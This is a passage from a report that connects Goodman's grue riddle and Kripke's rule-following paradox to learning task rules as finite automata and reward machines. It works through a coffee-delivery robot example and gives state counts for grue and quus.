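# Grue, rule-following and the inference of task rules from examples

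## What is a task rule, and what does it mean to infer one from examples?

A task rule determines which ways of carrying out a task count as doing it. People often teach such rules by example. A supervisor might show a new colleague a few jobs that went well and one or two that did not, then expect the colleague to manage the next job alone. Engineers try to teach machines in the same way, because writing out a rule in full is laborious and easy to get wrong. But a rule covers an unlimited number of possible cases and the examples include only a few of them, so rules that disagree about the remaining cases can fit the examples equally well.

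This difficulty appears in philosophy as Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction and as the rule-following problem that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. It also appears in computer science, in theorems about what a learner can and cannot recover about a finite-state machine from given evidence. A small invented task lets us state the difficulty exactly.

### The delivery robot

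A robot runs errands in an office building. Its log contains three kinds of event: *c* (it collects coffee), *m* (it passes the mail room) and *o* (it reaches the office). The person in charge wants coffee brought to the office, so the robot must collect coffee and later reach the office. Passing the mail room makes no difference. This rule, "coffee, then office", is the intended rule, meaning the one that the person who supplies the examples wants learned.

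The setting is a simplified version of a standard test problem used in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). In that problem, an agent moves around an office laid out as a grid, fetching coffee and mail, and must not step on the decorations.

A trace is a finite sequence of events that the robot logs while it attempts the task, such as *m c o*. A labelling function maps what happens in the environment to the event names the learner sees. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give an example on a twelve-by-nine grid in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts beside the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and goes down two squares to the office. The labelling function turns this walk into five entries: nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. Dropping the empty entries leaves the trace *c o*.

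The labelling function limits which rules can be expressed. If it has no label for stepping on a decoration, no rule over its events can forbid stepping on decorations. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) includes a case where the labels for coffee and office are ambiguous, so that one successful delivery can appear under more than one sequence of labels, and no machine reading those labels can reproduce the true reward. Designers usually supply the labelling function by hand, but *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) gives a method that learns it along with the rule.

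A task automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a trace one event at a time and outputs whether the robot has done the task. The automaton for "coffee, then office" has three states, and a table can describe all of its behaviour.

| Current state | on *c* | on *m* | on *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u0*: no coffee yet (start) | *u1* | *u0* | *u0* |
| *u1*: coffee in hand | *u1* | *u1* | *u2* |
| *u2*: done (accepting) | *u2* | *u2* | *u2* |

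On the trace *m c o* the machine stays in *u0* at the mail room, moves to *u1* at the coffee machine and to *u2* at the office. Because *u2* is the accepting state, the verdict is "right". On *o c* it stays in *u0* at the office and ends in *u1*, so the verdict is "wrong". The machine needs at least three states. The accepting state must differ from the others, and *u0* must differ from *u1* because visiting the office completes the task from *u1* but not from *u0*.

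A reward machine, introduced by Toro Icarte and colleagues, is a finite-state machine that takes events as input and gives rewards on its transitions. For a robot that keeps working after each delivery, two states are enough: empty-handed and carrying coffee. Event *c* moves the machine from empty-handed to carrying, event *o* moves it back and gives a reward of 1, and every other event gives 0 and leaves the state unchanged. The states serve as a memory of whether the robot has coffee, which is needed along with its position to determine whether arriving at the office deserves a reward.

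### What the learner gets to see

Work on inferring task rules draws on three kinds of evidence. The plainest is a set of traces, each labelled right or wrong. Suppose the person in charge supplies these:

- *c m o*: right
- *m c o*: right
- *o c*: wrong

A rule is consistent if it gives the right verdict on every example seen so far. Consistency is a weak standard of success. Habermehl and Loulergue (2026), in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, point out that an automaton can agree with the whole sample and still differ from the target, and that an automaton accepting the positive examples and nothing else is always consistent. For the delivery robot, that automaton would accept *c m o* and *m c o* but reject a route straight from the coffee machine to the office.

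Often no examples are labelled wrong. Bordais and Neider (2025) explain in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* that an observer can see what a system does but not what it cannot do. When no examples are labelled wrong, even the one-state automaton that accepts every trace is consistent with the sample.

Rewards along a trace carry more information than a single verdict on the whole trace. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), the learner sees a number after every event. The method keeps a sample of event sequences paired with reward sequences and looks for a machine that reproduces every pair. In the example above, the rule "the last event is the office" fits all three verdicts, has only two states, and is a smaller automaton than the intended one. But if the robot also received its rewards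 as it went, the trace *o c* would come with the rewards 0, 0. The first 0 refutes the rule, which would have given a reward on arrival at the office. When reward arrives on completion, a rewarded trace in effect supplies a verdict on each of its beginnings as well as on the whole.

Even so, some machine always fits the observed traces. Xu and colleagues build one mechanically, as a tree with a separate state for each prefix of each trace and the reward the environment gave on each branch. They then merge states as long as the result still fits. The machine predicts rewards for unseen traces only once states are merged.

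The remaining kind of evidence is demonstrations by a competent agent, without verdicts or rewards. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's competence at a task as the probability that its way of acting achieves the task. In the paper's opening example, an agent crosses a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and a recharging tile. It slips into the water and then, although it has a direct path to the recharging tile, goes out of its way to visit a drying tile. The detour suggests a rule that the agent must dry off after entering water before it recharges. The paper's algorithm infers such rules by looking for paths whose verdict, if reversed, would make the observed behaviour less surprising, and then sampling rules that fit the conjectured verdicts.

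This is a richer source than a list of successes, because the paths the agent chose not to take are also evidence, but it rests on more assumptions. If a skilled operator steers the robot along *m c o* when a shorter corridor to the coffee machine is open, that is some reason to think the mail room matters. If the mail room is on the only corridor, the same trace is no evidence either way. So the learner needs to know the building's layout and have some model of how a competent agent chooses. A learner without such a model has only positive examples, since, as *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) notes, demonstrations typically consist only of valid attempts. Shehab and colleagues also call the inference ill-posed because several reward machines can make the same way of acting optimal, and some differences between them would not show up in any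 behaviour.

### Two rivals that fit

The rule "mail, then office" also gives the right verdict on all three labelled traces. The robot passed the mail room before reaching the office in *c m o* and *m c o*, and it never passed the mail room in *o c*. The rule is plausible too, since *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) uses the same office with one machine for delivering coffee and another for delivering mail. The two automata have the same shape and the same three states, with *c* and *m* exchanged, so a learner that prefers the smaller automaton has no reason to choose one over the other.

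The other rival is "coffee, then office, for the first hundred deliveries only". Someone running a trial service might want precisely this. A single attempt does not show how many deliveries came before it, so the machine has to read the robot's log as one long trace. Joined end to end, the three attempts give *c m o m c o o c*. The two-state reward machine for "coffee, then office" pays 1 on the third event and 1 on the sixth, and nothing otherwise. The machine for "mail, then office" pays on exactly the same events, and so does the hundred-delivery machine, which needs 201 states: an empty-handed state and a carrying state for each of the hundred deliveries, and a last state that never pays again. (Finite-state machines can count to any fixed number in this way. What they cannot do, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, is count without a bound.)

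More evidence would separate some rules much sooner than others. The single trace *c o* separates the coffee rule from the mail rule. Separating the coffee rule from the hundred-delivery rule takes a log of at least 202 events, since the robot must complete a hundred deliveries and then one more. If that last delivery earns its reward, the log is still consistent with the two-hundred-delivery rule.

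Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not single out one hypothesis, though one may be true. In a textbook example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009), someone spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. If we know only this, we can tell that they did not buy six oranges, but we cannot choose between the remaining combinations, such as one orange with eight apples or two oranges with six. A draft of the fuller entry, *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, calls the suggestion that whatever evidence confirms a theory may confirm some rival about as well contrastive underdetermination.

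### Why there are always infinitely many

The rivals above might look like the result of a badly chosen sample. They are not, and the proof takes a few lines.

Let *S* be any finite set of traces, each labelled either right or wrong but not both. Some automaton *A* is consistent with *S*, for example the one that accepts exactly the traces labelled right.

Let *w* be any trace not in *S*. A simple chain of states, made up of a start state, one state for each event in *w* and a dead end, accepts only *w*. A combined machine can run *A* and this chain side by side on the same events and accept when exactly one of them accepts. It is also a finite automaton, because its states are pairs of states from two finite machines. *Closure Properties of Regular Languages* (Skulrattanakulchai, 2019) lists this combination, the symmetric difference, among the operations that always produce a set of traces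 finite automata can recognise when applied to such sets. The combined machine gives a different result from *A* only on *w*. Since *w* is not in *S*, the combined machine is also consistent with *S*.

Traces can be of any length, so infinitely many lie outside *S*. Each choice of *w* gives a different rule, because two such rules disagree about the traces on which they were altered. Infinitely many automata expressing different rules therefore fit *S*.

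For the delivery robot, let *w* be *c o*, which is not among the three examples. Reversing its verdict gives the rule "coffee, then office, except that the bare trace *c o* does not count". The construction guarantees an automaton with at most twelve states for this rule, and six are enough. Many more rules fit the examples when more than one verdict is open. There are 40 traces of three events or fewer, counting the empty one. The examples fix the verdicts on three of them, and verdicts can be assigned to the other 37 in about 137 billion ways. For each assignment, some finite automaton gives those verdicts and agrees with everything the person in charge has said.

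Most of these rules are silly, and the proof does not show that they are as credible as "coffee, then office". It also assumes no limit on the size of the automaton. With three events and at most three states, there are only finitely many machines (157,464 ways to fill in a three-state table and mark the accepting states, many of them equivalent), and examples can narrow a finite list, possibly to a single rule. Results in the field therefore depend on stated conditions. A rule is identifiable when a stated kind of evidence, under stated assumptions, determines it uniquely or up to a stated equivalence.

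The rest of this report asks whether there is always a fact about which rule is right, even when finite examples don't reveal it, or whether in some cases there is no such fact.

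## What does Goodman's riddle show, and what does grue look like as an automaton?

Nelson Goodman (1906–1998), an American philosopher, came to his riddle through the theory of confirmation, which studies when an observation makes a hypothesis more credible. In the early 1940s Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and others were trying to define confirmation exactly in terms of the logical form of sentences. Roughly, a red marble confirms "all the marbles are red" because it is an instance of that generalisation. Goodman's *A Query on Confirmation* (1946) raises a difficulty for every such definition.

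Suppose someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of ninety-nine days, the last of them VE day in May 1945, and every marble is red. We expect the hundredth to be red as well. Goodman defines a predicate S, which is true of a marble if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are S. On the theories Goodman was criticising, the draws therefore support "the hundredth marble is S" as strongly as "the hundredth marble is red". But the hundredth marble is drawn after VE day, so it is S only if it is not red, and the same evidence supports opposite predictions.

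Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support applying it to new cases. "Red" is projectible here and S is not. People make this judgement easily, but Goodman could not find the general rule behind it. He wrote that we choose which patterns to project by "practical criteria that so far seem to have escaped discovery and formulation".

### Emeralds

The famous version appeared in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which replaced the marbles with emeralds and S with "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours.

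Nothing changes colour on Goodman's definition, though people often take it to mean that grue things turn from green to blue. Let *t* be the first moment of 2030. An emerald that a jeweller examined in 2025 and found to be green is grue. An emerald that nobody looks at until 2035 is grue only if it is blue, and it may have been blue in the ground for millions of years. "All emeralds are grue" therefore means that the emeralds people examine before 2030 are green and all the others are blue. The confusion is understandable, since some philosophers use a simplified version on which things do change colour. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, calls a thing grue at a time if it is green then and the time is before 2020, or blue then and the time is after. An emerald that stays grue in this sense turns blue when 2020 begins.

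Suppose a gemologist records the place and date of every emerald she examines before *t*, and writes "green" each time. She could equally have written "grue", because by definition a stone examined before *t* is grue if and only if it is green. So if only the form of the entries counts, they confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But the two generalisations give different predictions about the next emerald examined after *t*. Each choice of *t* also defines a different grue, so the notebook supports infinitely many conflicting generalisations.

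The riddle also arises with ordinary words. Goodman's other example compares two generalisations of the same form. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some evidence that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no evidence that the other men there are.

Philosophers have usually concluded from grue that purely formal theories of confirmation fail. Boyce, in *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes*, argues that grue threatens Hempel's theory no more than Hempel's own paradox of the ravens does. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a white shoe seems to count in favour of the claim about ravens. If Boyce is right, anyone who accepts that the white shoe supports the claim about ravens can keep Hempel's definition of confirmation, though it would still not tell the gemologist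 which colour to expect.

### Why this is not Hume's problem

David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies us in expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, and argued that nothing could. Goodman thought the demand for such a justification was misplaced, because deduction cannot meet it either. We defend a deductive inference by citing a rule, and defend the rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we revise whichever we are less sure of. John Rawls later named this process reflective equilibrium. Goodman held that induction needs only this kind of justification, and that the remaining work is to state its rules.

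Grue is a problem even for someone who has no doubts about induction. Suppose we were guaranteed that the future will resemble the past. Emeralds found after *t* will resemble the earlier ones in being green if they are green, and in being grue if they are blue. The guarantee is useless until someone specifies the respect in which the future will resemble the past. Hume's account, that we predict out of habit, has the same gap. People have seen exactly as many grue emeralds as green ones, but they have formed a habit of predicting only green ones.

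For the delivery robot, Hume's doubt is whether past verdicts have any bearing on the next delivery. Goodman's riddle remains even if we are sure they do, because we still need to know whether a hundred good deliveries support "coffee, then office" or "coffee, then office, for the first hundred deliveries only".

### The objection that grue mentions a time

Most people's first reaction is that the definition of "grue" refers to a date and the definition of "green" does not. Carnap replied to Goodman along these lines, suggesting that the projectible predicates are the purely qualitative ones, whose definitions name no particular time, place or object.

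Goodman answered that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words are taken as basic. If "grue" and "bleen" are basic, a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. A person who grew up speaking this language would find "green" contrived, because its definition mentions a date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two languages are symmetrical in all their semantic and syntactic properties, so no semantic or syntactic test can separate the good predicates from the bad ones.

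The date is not essential. *A Query on Confirmation* includes a variant of S that is true of marble 100 if it is not red, and of any other marble if it is red. The numbers are only names and imply no order. The previous section made the same kind of change when it reversed an automaton's verdict on a single trace outside the sample to prove that infinitely many rules always fit. A predicate without a date can still be unsafe to project, as "is a third son" is.

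*A Query on Confirmation* points out that forbidding predicates like "red" and S from appearing together gains nothing. The theories that Goodman criticised did this in effect, because they required basic predicates to be logically independent, and "red" and S are not. But a language with S as its only basic predicate is as admissible as one with "red", and in that language the evidence confirms that the hundredth marble will be S.

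Several philosophers have looked for the asymmetry outside the definitions. Richard Swinburne observed that we can tell whether a thing is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein (1960) proposed a test with pictures. A painter can represent green with one pigment, but even a grue-speaking painter would need green paint for the period before *t* and blue paint for the period after. Goodman replied that a painter could represent grue by a patch of black and white cross-hatching. That would be unusual, but ruling it out for that reason appeals to what people are used to.

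Dorst thinks this exchange explains something puzzling in the book. If Goodman only wanted to mark off the predicates we in fact project, the date test might well be enough. We speak English, and defining "grue" in English requires a date, so it should not matter that speakers of another language would get a different result. On Dorst's reading, Goodman objects that the test works only if we add "in English", which makes the sorting depend on a habit of speech.

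A different strategy uses counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have been the case. If an emerald that was examined and found green had never been examined, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. This strategy depends on Goodman's definition and does not work against the version on which stones change colour. Frank Jackson (1975) argued that we may not project a predicate when we know that the observed things would have lacked it if they had lacked some feature common to the whole sample, such as having been examined before *t*. *Counterfactuals and Grue* distinguishes versions of this idea by whether the counterfactual must be known, merely believed, or simply true.

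This seems to be a good description of how a careful person reasons about emeralds, though it is less clear that it solves the riddle. We know that an emerald's colour does not depend on when someone looks at it, but we learned this from emeralds examined before *t*, which were also grue whenever anyone looked. If we conclude that their colour, rather than their grueness, is stable across times of examination, we have already projected colour.

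### Goodman's own answer: entrenchment

Goodman accepted that habit separates the predicates that support predictions from those that don't, and he built his theory on this. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it in past predictions. People have often used "green" this way and have almost never used "grue".

Goodman uses entrenchment only to choose between conflicting hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted. A supported hypothesis has some positive instances, an unviolated one has no counterexamples, and an unexhausted one has some cases still to be examined. If two hypotheses meet these conditions and conflict, the one with much better entrenched predicates overrides the other. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both meet them and have the same subject, but "green" is much better entrenched than "grue", so the green hypothesis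 overrides the grue one. A hypothesis is projectible if it meets the conditions and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. If two conflicting hypotheses meet the conditions and neither overrides the other, Goodman calls both nonprojectible.

These definitions give sensible results for the delivery robot. "Coffee, then office" would override the hundred-delivery rule, because people have relied on rules that never expire far more often than on rules that lapse after the hundredth case. "Coffee, then office" and "mail, then office" use equally familiar words, so neither overrides the other, and the three example traces do not justify projecting either rule.

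The most common objection to entrenchment is that it describes what we do and gives no reason to think it leads to the truth. If our ancestors had projected "grue" for centuries, then on Goodman's theory "grue" would be the projectible word, although the emeralds would be the same. Goodman did not regard this as a refutation. He thought that a rule of induction is justified if it captures the inferences we accept, and that demanding more repeats Hume's demand. So the disagreement is largely about what a solution should provide. Entrenchment may be a decent account of which inferences people accept, but it gives no grounds for betting on green after *t*.

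Entrenchment also puts new terms at a disadvantage. A newly coined word has no record, so if a hypothesis that uses it conflicts with one in familiar words, Goodman's theory favors the familiar one. He softened this by assigning entrenchment to the class of things a word picks out, so a new name for an old class inherits the whole record, and by letting a predicate inherit some entrenchment from another it derives from. The preference also lasts only until the evidence refutes the older hypothesis. Even so, a new and better way of classifying things starts at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with the facts.

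Counting classes instead of words creates a further difficulty, which is central to Dorst's thesis. To measure the entrenchment of a class, we must know which class people were talking about when they used a word, and every correct use of "green" before *t* was also a correct description of something grue. Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no easier to find out than the facts about nature they were supposed to replace, which leads to Kripke's problem about rules. Other critics challenged the theory on its own terms. Kahane offered counterexamples in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, and Andrzej Zabludowski published a series of attacks between 1974 and 1982 that Goodman and his collaborator Joseph Ullian answered.

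### Grue as an automaton

A program that infers automata from traces has no record of past predictions to use. Many such programs choose the automaton with the fewest states. This seems to be a neutral measure, and "grue" looks more complicated than "green". A later section discusses whether simplicity is a good guide to the right rule. The state counts below are new calculations, not published results, but they are short enough to check by hand.

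Suppose the gemologist examines one emerald at each time step, starting from step 1, and writes *g* for a green stone and *b* for a blue one. Her entries form a trace over two letters. The automaton for a generalisation accepts the trace as long as every entry agrees with that generalisation.

"All green" needs two states. The machine starts in an accepting state and stays there on every *g*. On a *b* it moves to a rejecting state and never leaves. One state is too few, because a one-state machine accepts either every trace or none.

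"All grue(*t*)" requires *g* at every step before *t* and *b* at every step from *t* onwards. The machine has to keep track of whether *t* has arrived. It uses one state for each number of stones examined so far, from 0 up to *t* − 1, and it stays in the last of these once *t* has come. With the rejecting state, that makes *t* + 1 states. For *t* = 5 there are six:

| Current state | on *g* | on *b* |
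|---|---|---|
| *s0*: no stones yet (start) | *s1* | reject |
| *s1*: one stone | *s2* | reject |
| *s2*: two stones | *s3* | reject |
| *s3*: three stones | *s4* | reject |
| *s4*: four or more stones | reject | *s4* |
| reject | reject | reject |

The machine cannot be made smaller, because any two counting states allow different numbers of further green stones. Merging two of them would make the machine accept a notebook with too many greens or reject a correct one.

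After four green stones, the notebook contains *g g g g*, and both automata accept it. The fifth stone will send one of them to its rejecting state. Until then, a learner that prefers fewer states will choose "all green", which has two states, over "grue", which has six. With *t* = 1,000, "grue" has 1,001 states and "all green" still has two. Counting states therefore seems to solve the riddle.

A gemologist who speaks the other language examines the same stones, writing *G* for a stone that is grue(5) and *B* for one that is bleen(5). For the first four stones, she writes *G* where the other notebook has *g*. From the fifth stone on, a green stone is bleen and a blue stone is grue, so she records six green emeralds as *G G G G B B*. In her notation, "all grue(5)" means *G* every time, and "all green" means *G* four times and *B* ever after. The first rule takes an automaton with two states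 and the second takes one with six.

| Generalisation | States in *g* and *b* | States in *G* and *B* |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 2 | 6 |
| All emeralds are grue(5) | 6 | 2 |

Each gemologist can follow the rule "prefer the smaller automaton" without error, and they will make opposite predictions about the fifth stone.

A machine with five states translates between the notebooks, reading one letter and writing one letter at each step. It needs only the counting states, with no rejecting state, because it does not accept or reject its input. In *s0* to *s3* it writes *G* for *g* and *B* for *b*. In *s4* it writes *B* for *g* and *G* for *b*, and it stays there. For a general *t* it has *t* states.

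The second gemologist can translate in the other direction using the same machine with its lower-case and capital letters exchanged. It copies her first four letters and exchanges the rest, so *G G G G B B* becomes *g g g g g g*. Exchanging two letters twice restores them, so the translator is its own inverse. This is Goodman's pair of definitions in mechanical form. An English speaker needs a machine that counts to *t* to reach "grue", and a speaker of the other language needs an identical machine to reach "green", so neither can call the counting a defect in the other's vocabulary.

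The translator also limits how far apart the two counts can be. Placing it in front of an *n*-state automaton in one vocabulary gives an automaton for the same generalisation in the other, with at most *t* × *n* states. For "all grue(5)" this gives ten states, five of which reject everything and merge into one, leaving the six in the table. The limit is loose, since *t* can be as large as we like.

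Giving the learner both vocabularies at once does not help. If each entry records whether the stone is green and whether it is grue, then "all green" and "all grue(5)" each need two states. Swinburne's observation may still point to a real difference, since a camera can detect green without a clock. But state counts cannot capture that difference, because states can be counted only after someone has chosen the letters.

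Goodman had noticed in 1946 that redescribing the evidence could change how strongly it confirms a prediction, even without strange predicates. He imagined a machine that tosses up one ball a minute, with every third ball red. We watch ninety-six tosses and predict that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. If we describe the evidence toss by toss, Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's theory gives the prediction a degree of confirmation of about 0.15 (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3). If we treat each run of three tosses as a single object, the degree is 1. The size of the automaton for this pattern also depends on the description. It needs four states if it reads one toss at a time, three to track the position in the cycle and one to reject, but only two if each possible triple is a single letter.

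He also saw that even if the ninety-six tosses show no pattern, treating them as one object makes the theory give a degree of confirmation of 1 to the hypothesis that the next ninety-six will repeat the same sequence exactly. In automata, a suitable alphabet can likewise let any pattern be expressed with few states. This hypothesis takes 97 states if the automaton reads one toss at a time, but only two if the alphabet has one letter for each possible run of ninety-six.

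### The labelling function as a vocabulary

In task inference, the labelling function supplies the letters, and more than one labelling function can look reasonable. Suppose the office is behind door 12 and the mail room behind door 14, and the two swap places just after the robot's hundredth delivery. One labelling function writes *o* when the robot reaches whichever room is currently the office, and *m* when it reaches the current mail room. Another writes *o* for door 12 and *m* for door 14. The two functions produce identical logs for the first hundred deliveries.

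With labels that follow the rooms, the reward machine for "bring coffee to the office" has two states. The machine for "bring coffee to door 12" has to give reward on *o* for a hundred deliveries and on *m* afterwards. It must count deliveries because no event in the log marks the move. It needs 202 states, one more than the hundred-delivery machine, because it has to keep giving reward after the count ends. With labels that follow the doors, the two state counts swap.

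Neither labelling function is as odd as "grue", and the person in charge might want the coffee to follow the people who drink it or to keep arriving at the table behind door 12. A learner that favours small machines will pick one rule or the other depending on the labels it received, and the first hundred deliveries will not show that the labels determined its choice. A method that learns the labelling function along with the rule, like the one from Shehab and colleagues, also has to infer which labelling to use, and the logs from before the move fit both equally well.

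## Is the rule-following problem the same puzzle?

In section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a teacher who trains a pupil to write out series of numbers on command. At the order "+2" the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, and he does every exercise correctly up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Pointing to the earlier numbers does not help, because they also fit his understanding of the order. He takes "+2" as most people would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

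So far this resembles the emerald case, with 1000 in place of the date, but Wittgenstein asks what made 1002 the right number to write, not what the pupil should have predicted. The teacher will say she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. She was probably not thinking of that step when she gave the order, and even if she was, there are infinitely many others she was not thinking of. In section 201 Wittgenstein states the difficulty as a paradox. A rule cannot determine what to do, because any action agrees with it on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so it makes no sense to speak of agreement or conflict at all.

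### Quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke (1940–2022) built an argument on this paradox in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He neither endorsed the argument nor insisted that Wittgenstein would have accepted it, so philosophers usually credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (The real limit is higher, but everyone has one.) She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He suggests that in the past she used "plus" for a different function, quus, which equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. If he is right, she has to answer 5 to keep using "plus" as she did before.

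The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is correct arithmetically, because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is correct as an answer to the question she heard only if she means addition by "plus", and the sceptic doubts only that she does. Kripke agrees that it is crazy to suggest she means something else, but he says that if the suggestion is false, some fact about her must make it false. The challenge is to name that fact.

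The example could have been about any word. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen repeats Kripke's case of "tabair", which applies to tables everywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, where it applies to chairs. Someone who learned the word "table" at home presumably never thought about the Eiffel Tower. What, then, makes it true that she did not mean tabair?

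### What each puzzle leaves open

Goodman asks which hypothesis to believe. He takes for granted that we know what "green" and "grue" apply to, and that an emerald in the ground has some colour. The evidence before *t* underdetermines which colour that is, but a person who digs up an emerald in 2035 and looks at it will settle the question for that stone.

Kripke's sceptic asks what fact makes it true that someone meant plus. If the sceptic is right, there is no such fact, and it is indeterminate which hypothesis is correct. More evidence would not help, since there is no fact for it to be evidence of. Asking the person to add 68 and 57 would not settle the question either, because if she says 125, the sceptic can reply that she is mistaken about what she used to mean.

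This is why the sceptic grants that her memory is perfect and that she has access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. If even she cannot point to the fact that she meant addition, the best explanation is that no such fact exists. On the usual reading, the conversation with the sceptic is only a dramatic device for reaching a conclusion about what facts there are. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees. As Verheggen describes Ginsborg's view, the argument starts from the woman's inability to know that 125 is the correct way to go on from her earlier answers, and without that knowledge she does not understand "plus" and so means nothing by it. Alexander Miller defends the usual reading against Ginsborg.

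The two questions also differ for the delivery robot. Suppose the person in charge has approved a hundred deliveries. The robot faces Goodman's riddle, because it has to decide which rule those approvals support. Kripke's problem is about the person. Talk of an intended rule assumes that she wants one rule in particular, but she may never have thought about the hundred-and-first delivery. The natural reply is that she would approve it if asked, which appeals to her dispositions, one of several kinds of fact that Kripke considers.

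### Past use, instructions and images

Kripke sets two requirements for any fact proposed as what makes the woman mean addition. It must single out addition from every rival, for all pairs of numbers, and it must show why she is justified in answering 125 to 68 + 57. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), almost everyone accepts the first requirement, but philosophers disagree about what the second means. Some take it to mean that she ought to answer 125, and others that her answer must not be a blind guess.

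Past use fails the first requirement, because she has done only finitely many sums and quus agrees with all of them.

Perhaps she also gave herself a general instruction. In Kripke's example, which Dorst goes through, the instruction for adding *x* and *y* is to count out *x* marbles into one heap and *y* into another, push the heaps together and count the result. But she has also applied the word "count" only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it normally, unless someone formed it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any further instruction that explains "count" uses words too, and the sceptic can reinterpret those.

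Mental images and feelings cannot show that she meant green either. A green patch that she imagines before *t* is also grue. If she stipulates that "green" covers whatever has the same colour as the patch, the same problem arises for "same colour". Kowalenko's *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox* repeats Kripke's answer that by "same colour" she may have meant "same schmolor", a relation that holds between grue things as sameness of colour holds between green things.

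### Dispositions

The woman has never added 68 and 57 before, but it may always have been true that she would have said 125 if asked. On the simplest dispositional account, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum.

One objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to answer questions about them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers, and her dispositions then fit quus as well as they fit plus.

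People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he means addition and has made a mistake. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function that adds without carrying, and his answer is correct. Preferring a simple description of his behaviour would make this worse, since an automaton that checks column by column whether an answer is a sum without carrying needs two states, and one that checks ordinary addition needs three.

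Kripke's third objection is that a disposition concerns only what she will say, not what she should say if she means addition. Many philosophers, including Åsa Wikforss, Kathrin Glüer and Anandi Hattiangadi, doubt this objection because they deny that meaning something by a word creates such obligations. The finitude and error objections do not depend on these obligations.

### A machine that embodies the rule

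Another suggestion is that the woman contains, or could build, a machine that adds. A machine's answers seem fixed in advance, even for sums nobody will ever give it. Automata make the suggestion precise. The addition machine below is standard, but the quus machine and its state count are new and unpublished.

The machine accepts if a proposed answer *z* is *x* + *y*. It reads the three numbers in binary, one digit of each per step, starting from the lowest digit. Shorter numbers get zeros in front so that all three have the same length. In the table, 011 means that the current digits of *x*, *y* and *z* are 0, 1 and 1.

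| Current state | moves to *no carry* on | moves to *carry* on |
|---|---|---|
| *no carry* (start, accepting) | 000, 011, 101 | 110 |
| *carry* | 001 | 010, 100, 111 |

Any other column sends the machine to a rejecting state that it never leaves, so it has three states. For 68 + 57 = 125 the columns are 011, 000, 101, 011, 011, 011 and 101, and the machine stays in *no carry* throughout and accepts. If the proposed answer is 5, the fourth column is 010 and the machine rejects. The same three states can check sums of numbers of any length.

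Quus is also finite-state, but its machine has more to remember. Until it has read six digits it cannot tell whether *x* or *y* will reach 57, which is 111001 in binary. It therefore keeps track of four things:

- whether *z* still agrees with the sum and, if so, what the carry is
- whether *z* still agrees with 5
- whether the digits of *x* so far make a number at least as large as the same digits of 57
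- the same comparison for *y*

After the sixth digit, any further 1 in *x* or *y* takes that number to 64 or more, so the machine can stop counting positions. After zero, one, two, three, four and five digits, there are respectively 1, 6, 12, 13, 15 and 15 combinations that can arise and can still end in acceptance. Six or more digits add three states, and a single rejecting state brings the total to 66. No two states can merge, because for any pair some continuation leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other.

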